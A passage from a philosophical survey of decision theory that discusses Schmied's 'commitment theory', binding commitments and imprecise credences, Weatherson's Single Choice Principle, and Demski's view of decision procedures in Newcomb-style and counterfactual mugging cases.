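Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes that people make one "great commitment" now, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied distinguishes decision theory, which is about which choices are rational, from commitment theory, which is about how people should force their future selves to be irrational. The proposal is supposed to give the same recommendations as functional decision theory without claiming that it is rational to pay Omega.

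Schmied's proposal can be understood in two ways. On the first reading, the great commitment is a causal change in oneself. Schmied compares it to telling yourself at night to get up early, which can make you get up even if you don't feel like it in the morning. Brains are physical systems, so what you think today can affect what you do tomorrow. On the second reading, the proposal is a new idea of "acting correctly", which Schmied says involves being loyal to one's past self and cooperating with her. If people ought to be loyal in this way whether or not anything has changed in them, this requirement is a norm across time.

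Suppose Sally cares only about money and can say only that the probability of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%. She is offered two bets. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Each bet looks good by some of her probabilities and bad by others, so it seems she may reject either. But if she rejects both, she gets nothing, whereas accepting both would have guaranteed her $5.

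Sally might reject bet A and plan to accept bet B. According to a summary in a 2026 thread on DiGiovanni's page, Adam Elga thinks this doesn't help because, when she comes to bet B, her beliefs and the money at stake are the same as if she had never heard of bet A. Elga thinks that if she doesn't mind breaking plans, a rule against breaking them is as groundless as a rule against breaking mirrors. DiGiovanni answers that he is proposing "binding commitments, not plans". Once Sally has bound herself to accept bet B, she no longer has a choice to make.

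One objection in the thread concerns whether Sally is required to bind herself. If she isn't, she can still lose the $5 without making a mistake. If she is, the requirement seems to come from judging the whole sequence of bets. A time-slice theorist can reply that the requirement applies to Sally when she is considering bet A. At that point she can see that binding herself protects her from ending up with nothing, and she needs no norm about what to do later.

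By this test, the great commitment fits time-slice rationality only if it changes what a person will do. One of Schmied's readers would give up a few hundred dollars to honour a commitment his past self would have made, but he would not burn to death for one, as he would have to in the case with the bomb in the left-hand box. If the commitment is a causal change, this reader has changed himself only up to a point and makes no mistake in saving his life, but if it is a norm of loyalty, he betrays his past self by doing so.

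An intermediate possibility is that the commitment might work by making a person want to be loyal, so that she would hate herself if she kept the money. This would be a present desire about one's own past, like the one Doody describes. If Ben had this desire in town, he would have sufficient reason to pay. Contrary to Schmied's description, he would no longer be irrational, because he would want most to pay.

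Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, since it must be good to commit to acts that it would have been good to commit to earlier. But like the pill that would make Clara pay, the commitment can come too late. One of Schmied's readers thinks it would make people updateless only about what they learn after making it.

Yudkowsky raises a related objection in the same discussion. A causal theorist who makes a great commitment becomes what people on LessWrong call Son-of-CDT, the successor a causal theorist would design for herself. Unlike a functional theorist, this successor still takes both boxes if the predictor gathered its evidence before the change. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell whether they would make the great commitment or adopt functional decision theory. That may be true of actual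 people, but it doesn't address the case of Clara, who is newly created.

Schmied also reassured readers who feared committing themselves to something crazy that, if the commitment turned out to require that, they could just decide they had never meant it. But someone who can decide this afterwards isn't bound in those cases. A predictor who understood her would know this, so her commitment would be one of the ineffective ones DiGiovanni worries about.

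In the sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics*, Schmied treats commitment theory as a starting point for discussion rather than the whole truth, and argues that the full updateless view needs metaphysical claims. Schmied believes these claims are true.

### Must planning and doing agree?

DiGiovanni and Schmied both accept that it can be rational to make oneself do something later that would otherwise be irrational. Dai objected to conceding this before anyone has ruled out a more elegant account, on which people should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the same proposal, thinks causal and functional decision theory are both right, the first about which act is rational and the second about which algorithm is rational. He takes Newcomb's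 problem to show that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act.

Brian Weatherson defends a principle that rules out some separations of this kind. His Single Choice Principle applies to problems in which the agent has only one real choice. If it is rational to decide in advance to do X if a certain point is reached, it must also be rational to do X then. The idea is that "What should I do if the coin lands tails?" and "The coin has landed tails, so what should I do?" are the same question.

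Defenders of resolute choice can reply that the two questions are about different things. Before the toss, Clara assesses the whole gamble, and most of its value comes from the $10,000 she would receive on heads. After tails, she assesses only what is left of the gamble, which can only cost her $100. A plan can be good as part of the gamble even though the act is bad by itself. Weatherson acknowledges that violating the principle doesn't expose anyone to a sure loss; the alleged fault is only an inconsistency.

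The principle also doesn't determine whether the plan or the act should change. An evidential theorist who plans to pay Omega and then refuses could make the two agree either by becoming updateless or by planning to refuse. One participant in the thread on DiGiovanni's page takes the second approach to the hitchhiker case. He thinks that only an act's future consequences matter, however one got there, and that plans should agree with later choices. He concludes that a driver who required certainty that he would pay would leave him in the desert, and he doesn't count this against his view.

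In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski rejects the idea that the two sides are answering different questions. A decision-point, in Demski's terms, is a state of mind together with a set of available acts. Someone who thinks of decision theory as advice asks which act is best at a given decision-point. Demski prefers to ask how well a whole decision procedure performs on a problem. The procedure can run several times in one problem, and one of those runs may be in a situation that Omega only imagines.

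Which procedure does best depends on what the procedure may believe when Omega consults it about an imaginary situation. If it may be certain that the coin really landed tails, updateless theory does best. If it has to allow for the possibility that it is only part of Omega's imagination, an updateful agent may pay too. Suppose Clara thinks she is equally likely to be the real Clara after tails and an imagined Clara after heads, and that she cares about the real Clara's money in both cases. By her current probabilities, paying is then worth

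½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and she doesn't need an earlier self or an old prior. But this Clara isn't certain that the coin landed tails, so her case doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection, which concerns an agent who is certain of the outcome.

Demski also argues that a real-world agent consists of many parts and decisions that share a purpose, as a shark's skin serves the shark by helping it glide through the water. On this view, good advice should serve that purpose and not set the decision-points against each other. DiGiovanni could answer that two deciders with different evidence don't become one by sharing values. Demski's principle concerns how choices at different decision-points fit together, so someone who believes that all rational norms are synchronic will want a reason to accept it.

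Even if one accepts it, it may not require Clara to pay. Under one test Demski considers, a procedure fails if another would be better for some decision-points and worse for none, with each judging by its own preferences. Never paying fails this test in the symmetric mugging, where always paying is better whichever way the coin lands. In the original mugging, if Clara before the toss and Clara after tails count as two decision-points that each care about their own prospects, paying is better for the earlier one and worse for the later one, so paying and refusing both pass. Demski's essay also allows an agent to refuse because she wants her money in the real world and not in some other one.
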